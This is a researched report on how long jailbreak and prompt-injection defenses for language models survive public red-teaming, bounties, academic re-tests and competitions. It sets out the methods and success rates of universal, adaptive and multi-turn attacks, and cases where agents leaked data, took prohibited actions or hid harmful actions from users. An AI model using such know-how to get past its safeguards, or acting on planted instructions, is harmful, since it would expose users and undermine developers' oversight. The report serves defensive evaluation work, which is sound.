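# How long new jailbreak defenses survive public adversarial testing

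## What jailbreak defenses are and how their survival is measured

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards should block. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pick up a great deal of technical knowledge in training, and some of it could help a person make a chemical weapon or break into a company's network. Developers therefore train their models to decline requests for such help, and some add separate systems that screen the conversation and can cut it off. Outsiders then try to get past these defenses. Testing with the developer's permission is called red-teaming. Some red-teamers enter public competitions or bug bounties, which pay people for reporting successful attacks, and others work for government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Other outsiders try to jailbreak the released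 product without permission.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, Davies said that a team at UK AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried. One model took the team about ten minutes, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. A defense that will probably be broken can still be worth having if breaking it takes a lot of time and effort, so it is worth measuring how long defenses last.

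### Why universal jailbreaks matter most

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many prohibited requests. Davies contrasts it with the one-off toxic replies that people post on social media, and says an attacker can reuse it to get accurate, harmful information.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why developers worry more about a jailbreak that works across many questions than about a single harmful reply. A non-expert trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon cannot check the science, so the model's answers have to be reliable. The work also has many stages, so the model has to answer the great majority of the person's questions in specific detail, and a jailbreak that works on only one question in five would not be enough.

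The same logic applies to hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, says that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns between attacker and model. If every turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and, according to OpenAI, the attacker's effort grows exponentially. Even if the effort simply added up, an attacker who needed 100 answers and took 20 minutes to find each jailbreak would spend more than 33 hours finding them, compared with 20 minutes for one universal jailbreak.

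There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". In a bounty on a prototype defense run by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a universal jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all ten questions in a fixed set. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, set the threshold at 75% of 72 requests in a single field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI asked its outside testers for prohibited output on "multiple examples" and then tried the promising attacks on longer tasks. An attack that draws answers to eight questions in ten would fail Anthropic's test but could pass FAR.AI's.

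### The layers of defense

Refusal training, the oldest layer, teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It works well on plain requests and much less well on disguised ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected only by its training, blocked 14% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, many of them modeled on the most effective known attacks. Davies found only a mild link between a model's capability and its robustness, and credited most of the progress to deliberate investment by developers.

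Much of that investment has gone into classifiers, separate models that screen what the user sends (input classifiers) or what the model writes (output classifiers). An output classifier can score an answer while the model is still writing it and stop it partway. Adding classifiers cut the success rate of the same kind of attack on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. But a classifier that sees only one side of a conversation can pass an answer that looks harmless without the question. In 2026, Anthropic described an "exchange" classifier that reads both sides together. It cut successful attempts in human red-teaming by more than half but increased computation by 50%.

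Classifiers also guard against only some harmful topics. Davies reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak on the biological requests its developer had chosen to guard, and about ten minutes on other harmful topics. This explains much of the confusion in public debate, where a company can report that a model is very robust and a user can post an appalling answer from it on the same day. Every classifier also involves a tradeoff between missing harmful requests and blocking harmless ones by mistake, which are called false positives. In OpenAI's tests on deliberately hard examples, its screening system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases.

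An activation probe is a small classifier that checks a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, for patterns associated with harmful content. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, a probe adds little computation. Anthropic found that probes and text classifiers catch different attacks. A probe works only on the model it was built for, and developers tend to use it as a first check. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, a suspicious probe result triggers a more careful check, which can still let the answer through by mistake.

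In account enforcement, the developer counts how often a user triggers the other layers over days or weeks, then warns, restricts or bans that user. This can detect a slow pattern that no single message reveals, but an attack that none of the other layers flags may leave nothing to count. A banned user may also open a new account unless the developer checks identities. OpenAI calls enforcement "a coarse tool" because network defenders send many of the same requests as attackers.

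Sharma and colleagues compare a stack of defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attack has to find a hole in every slice. These defenses all depend on the developer running the model. Once attackers have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, they can remove the guardrails, and Davies saw much less progress on preventing that.

### Four clocks

Time to break is the time or effort from the start of testing to the first successful attack. People report it in calendar days, attacker hours (the total working time of everyone who tried), queries (the messages or attempts sent to the model), or the dollar cost of the attack.

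Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 produced figures for all four. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of the seven-day test. By the end, 339 people had spent roughly 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats, and Anthropic had paid $55,000 in prizes. One tester working 40 hours a week would need almost two years to match those hours. The total covers the whole week, so the effort before the first success was somewhat smaller.

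A hypothetical example shows how much the measures of survival can differ. Suppose a defense has one hole, finding it always takes 6,000 queries, and a person working by hand sends 100 queries an hour. Each query costs two cents, and an hour of labor costs $100.

| Who finds the hole | Calendar time | Attacker hours | Queries | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve hobbyists, five hours each, spread over three months | 90 days | 60 | 6,000 | $6,120 |
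| 600 contestants, all working at once | 6 minutes | 60 | 6,000 | $6,120 |
| One person who writes a script and leaves it running | 8 hours | 1 | 6,000 | $220 |

The defense is the same in every row, but its developer could truthfully say it lasted three months, and a critic could truthfully say it took an hour of work to break. Real searches depend on luck and skill rather than taking a fixed number of queries, but the distortion is the same.

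Each measure also has a weakness. Attacker hours are usually an estimate. For the earlier bounty, Sharma and colleagues used usage logs, corrected with participants' own reports, to estimate a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Attacker hours also capture very little of automated attacks. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which can be converted to dollars but not to human effort. Dollar figures depend on which costs are counted. Anthropic's $55,000 is what the defender paid out, and the attackers' own costs are unknown. Timm and colleagues estimated that finding one universal jailbreak would cost an attacker about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those figures cover model usage fees and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than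 for estimating the cost of a real attack.

### What a test has to fix in advance

A defense's measured survival time depends on when the count starts. Anthropic opened its demonstration on February 3 but announced cash prizes only on February 5, so the first full pass, on the sixth day, came about three days after the prizes were announced. Private testers had access to GPT-5.6 from June 3, 2026, five weeks before OpenAI published its system card, so counting from launch leaves out everything they found and OpenAI repaired.

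Measured survival also depends on how a break is defined. Four people got through all eight questions in the demonstration. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, so that week had one, two or four breaks, depending on the definition. In the earlier bounty, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept releasing text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifier, which is fair when evaluating the classifier alone, but much less so when evaluating whether the system as installed would have withstood the attack.

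Someone also has to judge whether an attack succeeded. The automated graders used by Timm and colleagues missed 23.6% of the responses that human reviewers considered real jailbreaks, so the study's counts are probably low. Developers often grade reports themselves, and in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that the grading rules are unpublished and differ between companies, although a shared severity scale for cyber jailbreaks appeared in 2026. Both are involved in the issue themselves. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper once reported a universal jailbreak to xAI and got only an automated response. Still, if the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether two companies mean the same thing by a serious break.

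The choice of attackers can affect measured survival more than any other factor. On Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks were universal, compared with 385 of 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same set of techniques. Access also matters. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 with grey-box access, which means it had inside information that ordinary users lack, including the wording of the policy and live readings from the classifiers. It often developed universal jailbreaks within hours. An outsider without those readings would presumably need longer, but nobody has measured how much longer.

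Testers' motives need the same attention. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch how a developer could use test results to argue that its safeguards keep risk low. They want testers who earn more when they break more and who own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder gains from a clean result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that bounties with strict confidentiality agreements may put off skilled people. This is plausible but not yet established, since their evidence is mostly comments on a web forum.

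Finally, the defense may change while the test is running. Anthropic froze its classifiers for the demonstration, so testers spent all 3,700 hours attacking the same system. OpenAI repaired its system between rounds with UK AISI, which found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. Each repair creates a new system, so survival time should be measured from the latest repair. If a developer patches jailbreaks daily, a real attacker may get only a few answers from one before it stops working, while a tester could get through the entire list of questions in one sitting. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest patching during the test after a set number of successful answers. They would also leave testers' accounts open and add a time penalty for each ban a tester would have received. Their method produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent, which is more informative than the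 time of the first success.

### Tests that end without a break

Many tests stop before anyone succeeds. In Anthropic's first bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months and found no universal jailbreak. Statisticians call such a result censored. In a medical trial, for example, researchers know that patients still alive when the study closes survived at least that long, but not how much longer they will live. Likewise, the bounty shows that the prototype withstood at least 3,000 hours of attempts by those participants under those rules.

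Throwing out censored results makes defenses look weaker than they are, because only the failures remain. Treating censored results as proof of safety is worse. For models on which they found no universal jailbreak, Timm and colleagues properly give the cost as "more than $14,200", with 95% confidence, instead of calling the models secure. Even Grok 4.5, the cheapest model to break overall, has that entry for biology, compared with $102 for chemistry.

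A lower bound also applies only to the kind of attack used in the test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, but its test left out adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts against the particular defense. UK AISI, which could adjust its attacks and had inside information, repeatedly broke the same model's cyber safeguards before launch. OpenAI had worked to fix the reported jailbreaks by the time FAR.AI ran its test, so the two groups did not test quite the same system, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

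### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is a third party who plants instructions in text, such as a web page or email, that the model will read while working for an innocent user. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that lists jailbreaking and indirect prompt injection as separate ways around a safeguard. However, OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override a developer's instructions to the model, which is closer to a jailbreak by the definitions here.

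Jailbreaking and prompt injection share some techniques and are often grouped together, but a result for one is weak evidence about the other. Banning the account does little against prompt injection, since the account belongs to the victim. Universality also matters less, because a single successful injection may be enough if it makes the model send out a private file. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's test of known injection attacks arriving through connected services, during the same period that UK AISI was finding universal jailbreaks in the model's cyber safeguards.

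## Research defenses tested again by other researchers

Many jailbreak defenses begin as research papers, and no one offers a bounty for breaking them. Their hardest test usually comes when other researchers obtain the code and try to break it. Researchers were testing defenses for image classifiers this way years before they tested defenses for chatbots.

### Two rounds with image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defenses against such images. They counted thirteen defense papers at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, and chose the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the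 model but offered no mathematical proof.

Of the nine defenses Athalye and colleagues tested, six failed completely and a seventh failed partly. One defense's paper had reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed a stronger kind as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to run it, and accuracy fell to zero. The two defenses that held both trained the classifier on adversarial images. One kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other kept about 15%, close to the 16% its paper had claimed.

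The re-test appeared in February 2018. According to RBC Borealis' *Our key takeaways ICLR 2018* (2018), an AI lab's notes from the event, seven of eight defense papers had been broken before the conference started.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen more defenses from ICLR and two other major conferences. In 2017 almost no authors had tried adaptive attacks on their own defenses, but by 2020 nearly all did. The new attacks still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defenses well below the published figures, though not always to zero. The team had expected one defense to resist, but cut its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Twelve of the thirteen author groups acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other never replied.

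Of these thirteen defenses, one is dated 2018, seven 2019 and five 2020. The re-test came out in February 2020, so by these dates the oldest had stood for between 14 and 25 months and the newest for less than two. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, wrote that four people had spent two months on all thirteen. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) includes a keystroke recording of an attack on another published defense. That attack took two and a half hours, starting from a first look at the code.

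### Twelve defenses for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same for language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, picked twelve defenses to cover four approaches:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text.
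- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign retrain the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

Of the twelve defenses, only RPO and Circuit Breakers target jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection, so the result is weaker evidence about jailbreak defenses than its reputation suggests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), for instance, cites it as success above 90% against twelve jailbreak defenses. That overstates both the number of jailbreak defenses tested and the attacker's success rate, which stayed below 90% against two of the twelve defenses in the main tests.

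Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. The MetaSecAlign paper reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant handles simulated email, calendars and files, but the adaptive attack reached 96%. The Data Sentinel paper reported almost no missed attacks, but the re-test got past the defense every time.

| Defense | Success of the adaptive attack | Publication date | Months to October 2025 |
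|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | Every case tested | February 2024 | 20 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | March 2024 | 19 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | October 2024 | 12 |
| RPO | 98% | November 2024 | 11 |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 2024 | 10 to 21 |
| Protect AI | 90% | 2024 | 10 to 21 |
| PromptGuard | 94% | May 2025 | 5 |
| Data Sentinel | Every case tested | May 2025 | 5 |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% | July 2025 | 3 |
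| PIGuard | 71% | July 2025 | 3 |
| MELON | 89% | 2025 | 9 or less |
| Model Armor | 90% | Unknown | Unknown |

The dates come from the study's reference list, which sometimes gives a later version of a paper, so some of the true intervals are probably longer. The rates for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, MELON and the four detectors are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with those defenses installed. An attacker who knew how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time against it on a different model.

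Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two AgentDojo prompting defenses, but that figure comes from Spotlighting on a model that MetaSecAlign's training had already hardened. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same fixed attacks succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% with no defense, so Spotlighting barely helped there, even against these easier attacks.

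The attack's success also depended heavily on the model. With no added defense, the automated attack succeeded in 100% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75% on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced that rate to 47% and PIGuard reduced it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but they did not test this. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

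### What the human attackers added

The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It covered five of the twelve defenses. All five were designed to stop prompt injection, so the competition provides no direct evidence about jailbreaks. Participants did not know whether a defense was running.

At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both humans and the automated search attempted. The search succeeded on 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison is slightly unfair to the search, because hundreds of people might attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, a developer who ran only the automated attack would have judged about nine of the 29 scenarios safe even though a person could break them.

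Most individual submissions failed, though. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so a typical success took roughly 28 times as many tries. On the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), perhaps because different people tried the two versions. The success rate rounds to 0.0% in three of the defended challenges, which seems to conflict with the claim that competitors beat every challenge. The wins may have been extremely rare, or the team may have counted them under a looser rule. The main results do use such a rule, which ignores whether the assistant also finished the user's task.

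### Why the intervals say little about strength

All twelve survival intervals end in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues published their results, so a longer interval doesn't mean that a defense was harder to break. Spotlighting lasted 19 months and PIGuard lasted three, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro the median successful search took 14 queries against Spotlighting and 46 against PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues state that their aim was "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense", and they gave their attackers plenty of computing power.

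A defense's survival time can also be overstated because an earlier attack was missed. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that Schwinn and Geisler had already reached 100% success against both released Circuit Breakers models by making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. October 2025 is therefore too late an end date for Circuit Breakers.

Defenses will probably survive for less time as re-testing takes less work, even if new defenses are no weaker than old ones. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a 75% success rate against 24 simplified versions of image defenses, though it did much worse on real research code. A year later, in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents invented attacks that succeeded 100% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Against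 GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a safety model from OpenAI, the agents' attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

### Why authors' own tests mislead

Many authors test a defense on a fixed set of known attacks, and some train the defense on similar ones. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), MetaSecAlign stopped essentially all of the standard template attacks, but it failed 96% of the time when Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adjust. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) re-tested seven of the twelve defenses on a small open model and found the same gap. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign did well against fixed attacks but let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. That test used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so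 50% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

Some researchers test their own defense against an adaptive attack, but a weak one. In the original tests of JBShield, a jailbreak defense that reads a model's internal activations, attacks modified to evade it had a reported success rate of 0%. Derya and Sunar built a stronger attack that succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and 53.4% in the setting where it did best. Their attacker had full access to the model, which users of commercial chatbots don't have, but the original tests gave attackers similar access.

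Sometimes a defense's original test is faulty. The paper on SABRE, an image defense accepted at a top security conference in 2024, reported that the defense cut the success of the best attacks from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) showed that correcting a single line of code raised attack success to 100%. SABRE's developers responded by adding components that the original paper had not described, and this cycle of break and repair repeated three more times.

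Carlini's explanation is mostly about incentives. A researcher who has spent six months on a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences seldom publish negative results. Reviewers could demand stronger tests, but each major conference was receiving fifty to a hundred defense papers, and too few reviewers knew how to check them. None of this requires bad faith, since researchers with limited time will naturally spend it on work that can lead to a paper.

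Researchers who test someone else's defense have an incentive to break it. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that a surprising break is easier to publish than a gradual improvement in security. A group that fails to break a defense may therefore never publish the result, which would make defenses look weaker in the published record than they are. To avoid this bias, Tramèr and colleagues reported results for every defense they had initially selected, and they broke all thirteen.

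### Prototypes and layers

Most of these defenses are research prototypes, and commercial systems may be harder to break. A commercial system has several layers, its developer can patch it and ban accounts, and attackers cannot see inside it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search attack the detectors' confidence scores, which an ordinary user would not have. Anthropic's classifiers, as the bounty in the previous section showed, have held out for thousands of attacker hours. But the list also includes Model Armor, which is a Google product, and PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector, which anyone can install. The automated attack beat all three at least 90% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

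A weak defense may still be useful as one layer if it makes an attack harder. Only some of the twelve defenses did this. On GPT-5 Mini, the median successful attack took 58 queries with no added defense and 110 with MELON. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting raised the median from 13 to 14. These medians leave out scenarios that the attack never broke, so they understate the added difficulty somewhat. An attacker with a script can easily send fifty extra queries, but they could matter a lot if every failed attempt brings a user closer to a ban.

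However, simply adding more layers is not enough. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined several weak image defenses and found that the combination was not much stronger than its parts. Nasr and colleagues likewise got past stacked detectors, though they still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Layers should help most when they fail in different ways, since two detectors trained on similar examples will tend to miss the same attacks.

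### Re-tests in 2026, and what has held

Some jailbreak defenses fail even against attacks that were not adapted to them. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defenses on six open models, using 100 jailbreak prompts that were already public. One defense flagged nothing in 3,000 trials, and another made the attacks more successful. A third, which monitors whole conversations, missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks, although Pratap and colleagues had to supply part of its decision rule themselves. Three of the six came with mathematical guarantees, which are valid but depend on assumptions about the attack that these prompts did not meet.

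*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that leading defenses against prompt injection remained vulnerable to adaptive attack across 13 benchmarks, even when the attacker could see only the system's outputs.

A few defenses have held so far. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine defended setups. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts. Filtering secrets is presumably easier than classifying jailbreaks, because a developer knows the secrets in advance, while harmful advice can take too many forms to list.

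Derya and Sunar also proposed a replacement for JBShield. Their best attack on the replacement succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked, which most authors don't do with their own defenses, but it still needs testing by other researchers.

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of prompt-injection defenses, which includes a system called CaMeL, because most of their attacks were bound to fail against these defenses. These systems plan the assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, so a planted instruction cannot change the plan. They work only for tasks the assistant can plan in advance, and they offer little protection against jailbreaks, where the attacker is the person asking for the plan.

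Commercial models may also be getting harder to attack. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), an adaptive attacker broke only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries on Gemini Flash 3.6, which was running with Google's protections outside the model. A year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had broken every scenario on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least half of them within 13 queries. The comparison is rough because the attackers were different, and 25 queries is a small budget, given that the median successful attack on GPT-5 Mini in 2025 took 58.

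## Public red-teaming competitions

In an open competition, hundreds of people attack the same commercial models, and those who succeed get paid. Re-tests of research defenses usually involve only a handful of specialists. Many of the published results come from Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh that runs an online platform called the Arena. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company had held 19 public challenges by December 2026 and paid out more than $1 million.

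### How a competition works

The organizer publishes a list of target behaviors, such as getting a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. Participants try to elicit each behavior from each model through a chat window. The models have code names, which makes it harder to single out one company's product. In the competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), every participant saw a different set of code names.

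*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long competition that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, with $171,800 in prizes. Much of the money went to those with the most breaks. According to Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, $300 also went to the first person to break every behavior on a given model in a given week. Another 20 people won $500 each for reporting harmless requests that the models refused. Without such a check, a model that refused everything would look perfectly secure.

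An automated judge evaluated each submission in that competition, and participants could appeal its decisions to human reviewers at UK AISI. Participants have no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepts a failed attack, so the remaining errors probably inflate the count of successful attacks. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge when they later selected attacks for a benchmark.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could test an attack in as many chats as they liked before submitting it for judging. Their 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 chats but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Below, an "attempt" means a chat unless stated otherwise.

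### The 2024 championship and circuit breakers

Gray Swan's first competition opened on September 7, 2024. Gray Swan (2024) reported 631 participants, 25 models, 100,000 attempts and $40,000 in prizes. The targets included instructions for making drugs and explosives, so the competition tested jailbreaks and not prompt injection. Each attempt was limited to one message.

Three of the 25 models were Gray Swan's own, called Cygnet. Cygnet relies on circuit breakers, a training method that Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) had introduced that June in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. A model with only refusal training can still produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to prevent this by disrupting the internal activity that produces the answer.

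The training uses two sets of text. On harmful answers, it penalizes the new model whenever its activations point in the same direction as the original model's, until the two are at right angles. On ordinary conversations and proper refusals, it penalizes any change from the original. The first penalty has nearly all the weight at the start, and the two have equal weight by the end. The developer has to list the kinds of harmful output to prevent, but not the possible attacks.

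A small Llama 3 model with ordinary refusal training complied with an average of 38.1% of harmful requests across ten test conditions. Circuit breakers lowered the average to 3.8%. The first Cygnet, which added other controls on the model's activations, averaged 0.8%, and its only failures came from an attack that requires access to the model's internals.

Participants broke the other models at the championship quickly, according to Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026, *Fortune*). Fredrikson recalled that open models from Chinese labs were often the easiest to break and gave way within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but he said clever participants could usually break them within about a day.

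Croft, a participant, reports in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits* that nobody broke the three Cygnet models in the first 24 hours. Gray Swan extended the competition to a month, and Croft reports that the three were still unbroken at the end. They therefore survived for at least about a month, compared with roughly a day for the best of the other models. If participants had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have received about 4,000.

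This evidence is weaker than it appears because it rests mostly on one participant, who later co-authored the 2025 competition paper by Zou and colleagues. Croft also says that Gray Swan's automated filters redacted some of the models' answers before the participant could claim a win. If the filters also covered the Cygnet models, they may account for some of the resistance to jailbreaks that was credited to training.

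The one-message rule probably mattered even more. Between July 27 and August 7, 2024, a month before the championship, experienced red-teamers at Scale AI attacked Cygnet in back-and-forth conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that the red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 harmful requests. Up to three people worked on each request, for at most 30 minutes each, and a successful attack took 16.5 minutes on average. Across the defenses tested on these requests, 92% of the successful attacks needed more than one message.

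The championship's three Cygnet models may have been newer versions, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But the Scale AI result is the better measure of how long circuit breakers hold against a human attacker, because a real user can send a second message. It also agrees with the 100% success rate that Nasr and colleagues later reached with an adaptive attack on the published version.

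By June 2025, participants had claimed the whole $7,000 prize fund in a multi-message challenge on the Arena, while $4,000 of the $42,000 for the continuing one-message challenge was still unclaimed. Gray Swan did not list which models the unclaimed money was for.

### The 2025 agent competition

The competition with UK AISI ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. It tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases or online shops to take actions. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed on every target behavior at least once.

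About one attempt in 29 succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models. Gray Swan (2025) reported a success rate of 1.47% (about one in 68 attempts) against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode and 6.49% (about one in 15) against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The paper's best-known figure is that nearly all agents violate their policies on most behaviors "within 10–100 queries". Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks that had already succeeded in the competition and ran them against 19 models. One query broke 20% to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. The figure therefore applies to an attacker who already has working attacks, and it excludes the 1.8 million attempts made to find them.

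The leaderboard better shows how long fresh attackers needed. It records when someone first broke all of a week's behaviors on each model, but not the hour the week began. In the first week, someone finished Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning) about 91 hours after someone else had finished Llama 3.3 70B. In the next three weeks, that gap was 22, 25 and 23 hours. It may have shrunk because participants learned how to attack Claude, or because the later behaviors were easier.

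These finishing times are also a noisy measure of strength. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the sixth of the 22 models to fall, in the fourth week. It fell before Llama 3.1 405B, even though attempts on the Llama model succeeded more than three times as often over the whole competition. One skilled person can change the order by choosing to start with a particular model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections in the same results

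Zou and colleagues call all 1.8 million attempts prompt injections, but the competition included both indirect prompt injections and direct attacks, in which participants chatted with the agent.

| Target behavior | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopting a harmful goal | 7.0% | Not tested |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
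| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The paper's combined average of 12.7% cannot be a share of all attempts, since 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts is only 3.4%. A similar gap in the 2026 figures suggests that the table may count submissions instead. If both columns use the same denominator, the comparison between them should still hold, with indirect attacks succeeding almost five times as often as direct ones.

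The 4.8% for direct attacks on prohibited content is the closest of these figures to a jailbreak rate. But that category included copyrighted text and scams, and many of the other direct attacks only broke a business's rule for its assistant, such as a price limit. The competition is therefore weak evidence of how long safeguards against weapons-related requests would last.

### Newer models

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition with 464 participants. It tested only indirect prompt injection, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the harmful action from its user. All 13 models failed at least once. The newest Gray Swan competition, Hazard Hunt, ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, with 24 models.

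| Competition | Hardest model | Attempts per break | Easiest model | Attempts per break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to April 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 68 | Llama 3.3 70B | 15 |
| Published March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 200 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | About 330 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 9 |

The models that are hardest to break now take roughly five times as many attempts per break as in early 2025, while the easiest to break have not improved. This trend is approximate because the tasks, judges and participants changed between competitions. Gray Swan describes attempts as user messages in its overall totals, and if the November figure uses that definition, one long chat could count as many attempts.

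None of these competitions has published the number of queries before the first break for each model. The average number of queries per break is a different measure, and it pools beginners with experts and easy behaviors with hard ones. Dziemian and colleagues found that breaks accumulated at a roughly steady rate on every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of successful attacks.

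Claude Opus 4.5 also withstood every attack on 24 of the 37 behaviors in the main results, whereas no model in 2025 did so on any behavior. But Opus 4.5 received only about 12,000 attempts, or some 320 per behavior, compared with about 2,500 per behavior for the hardest model to break in 2025. With that many attempts, attackers would presumably have succeeded on some of those 24 behaviors.

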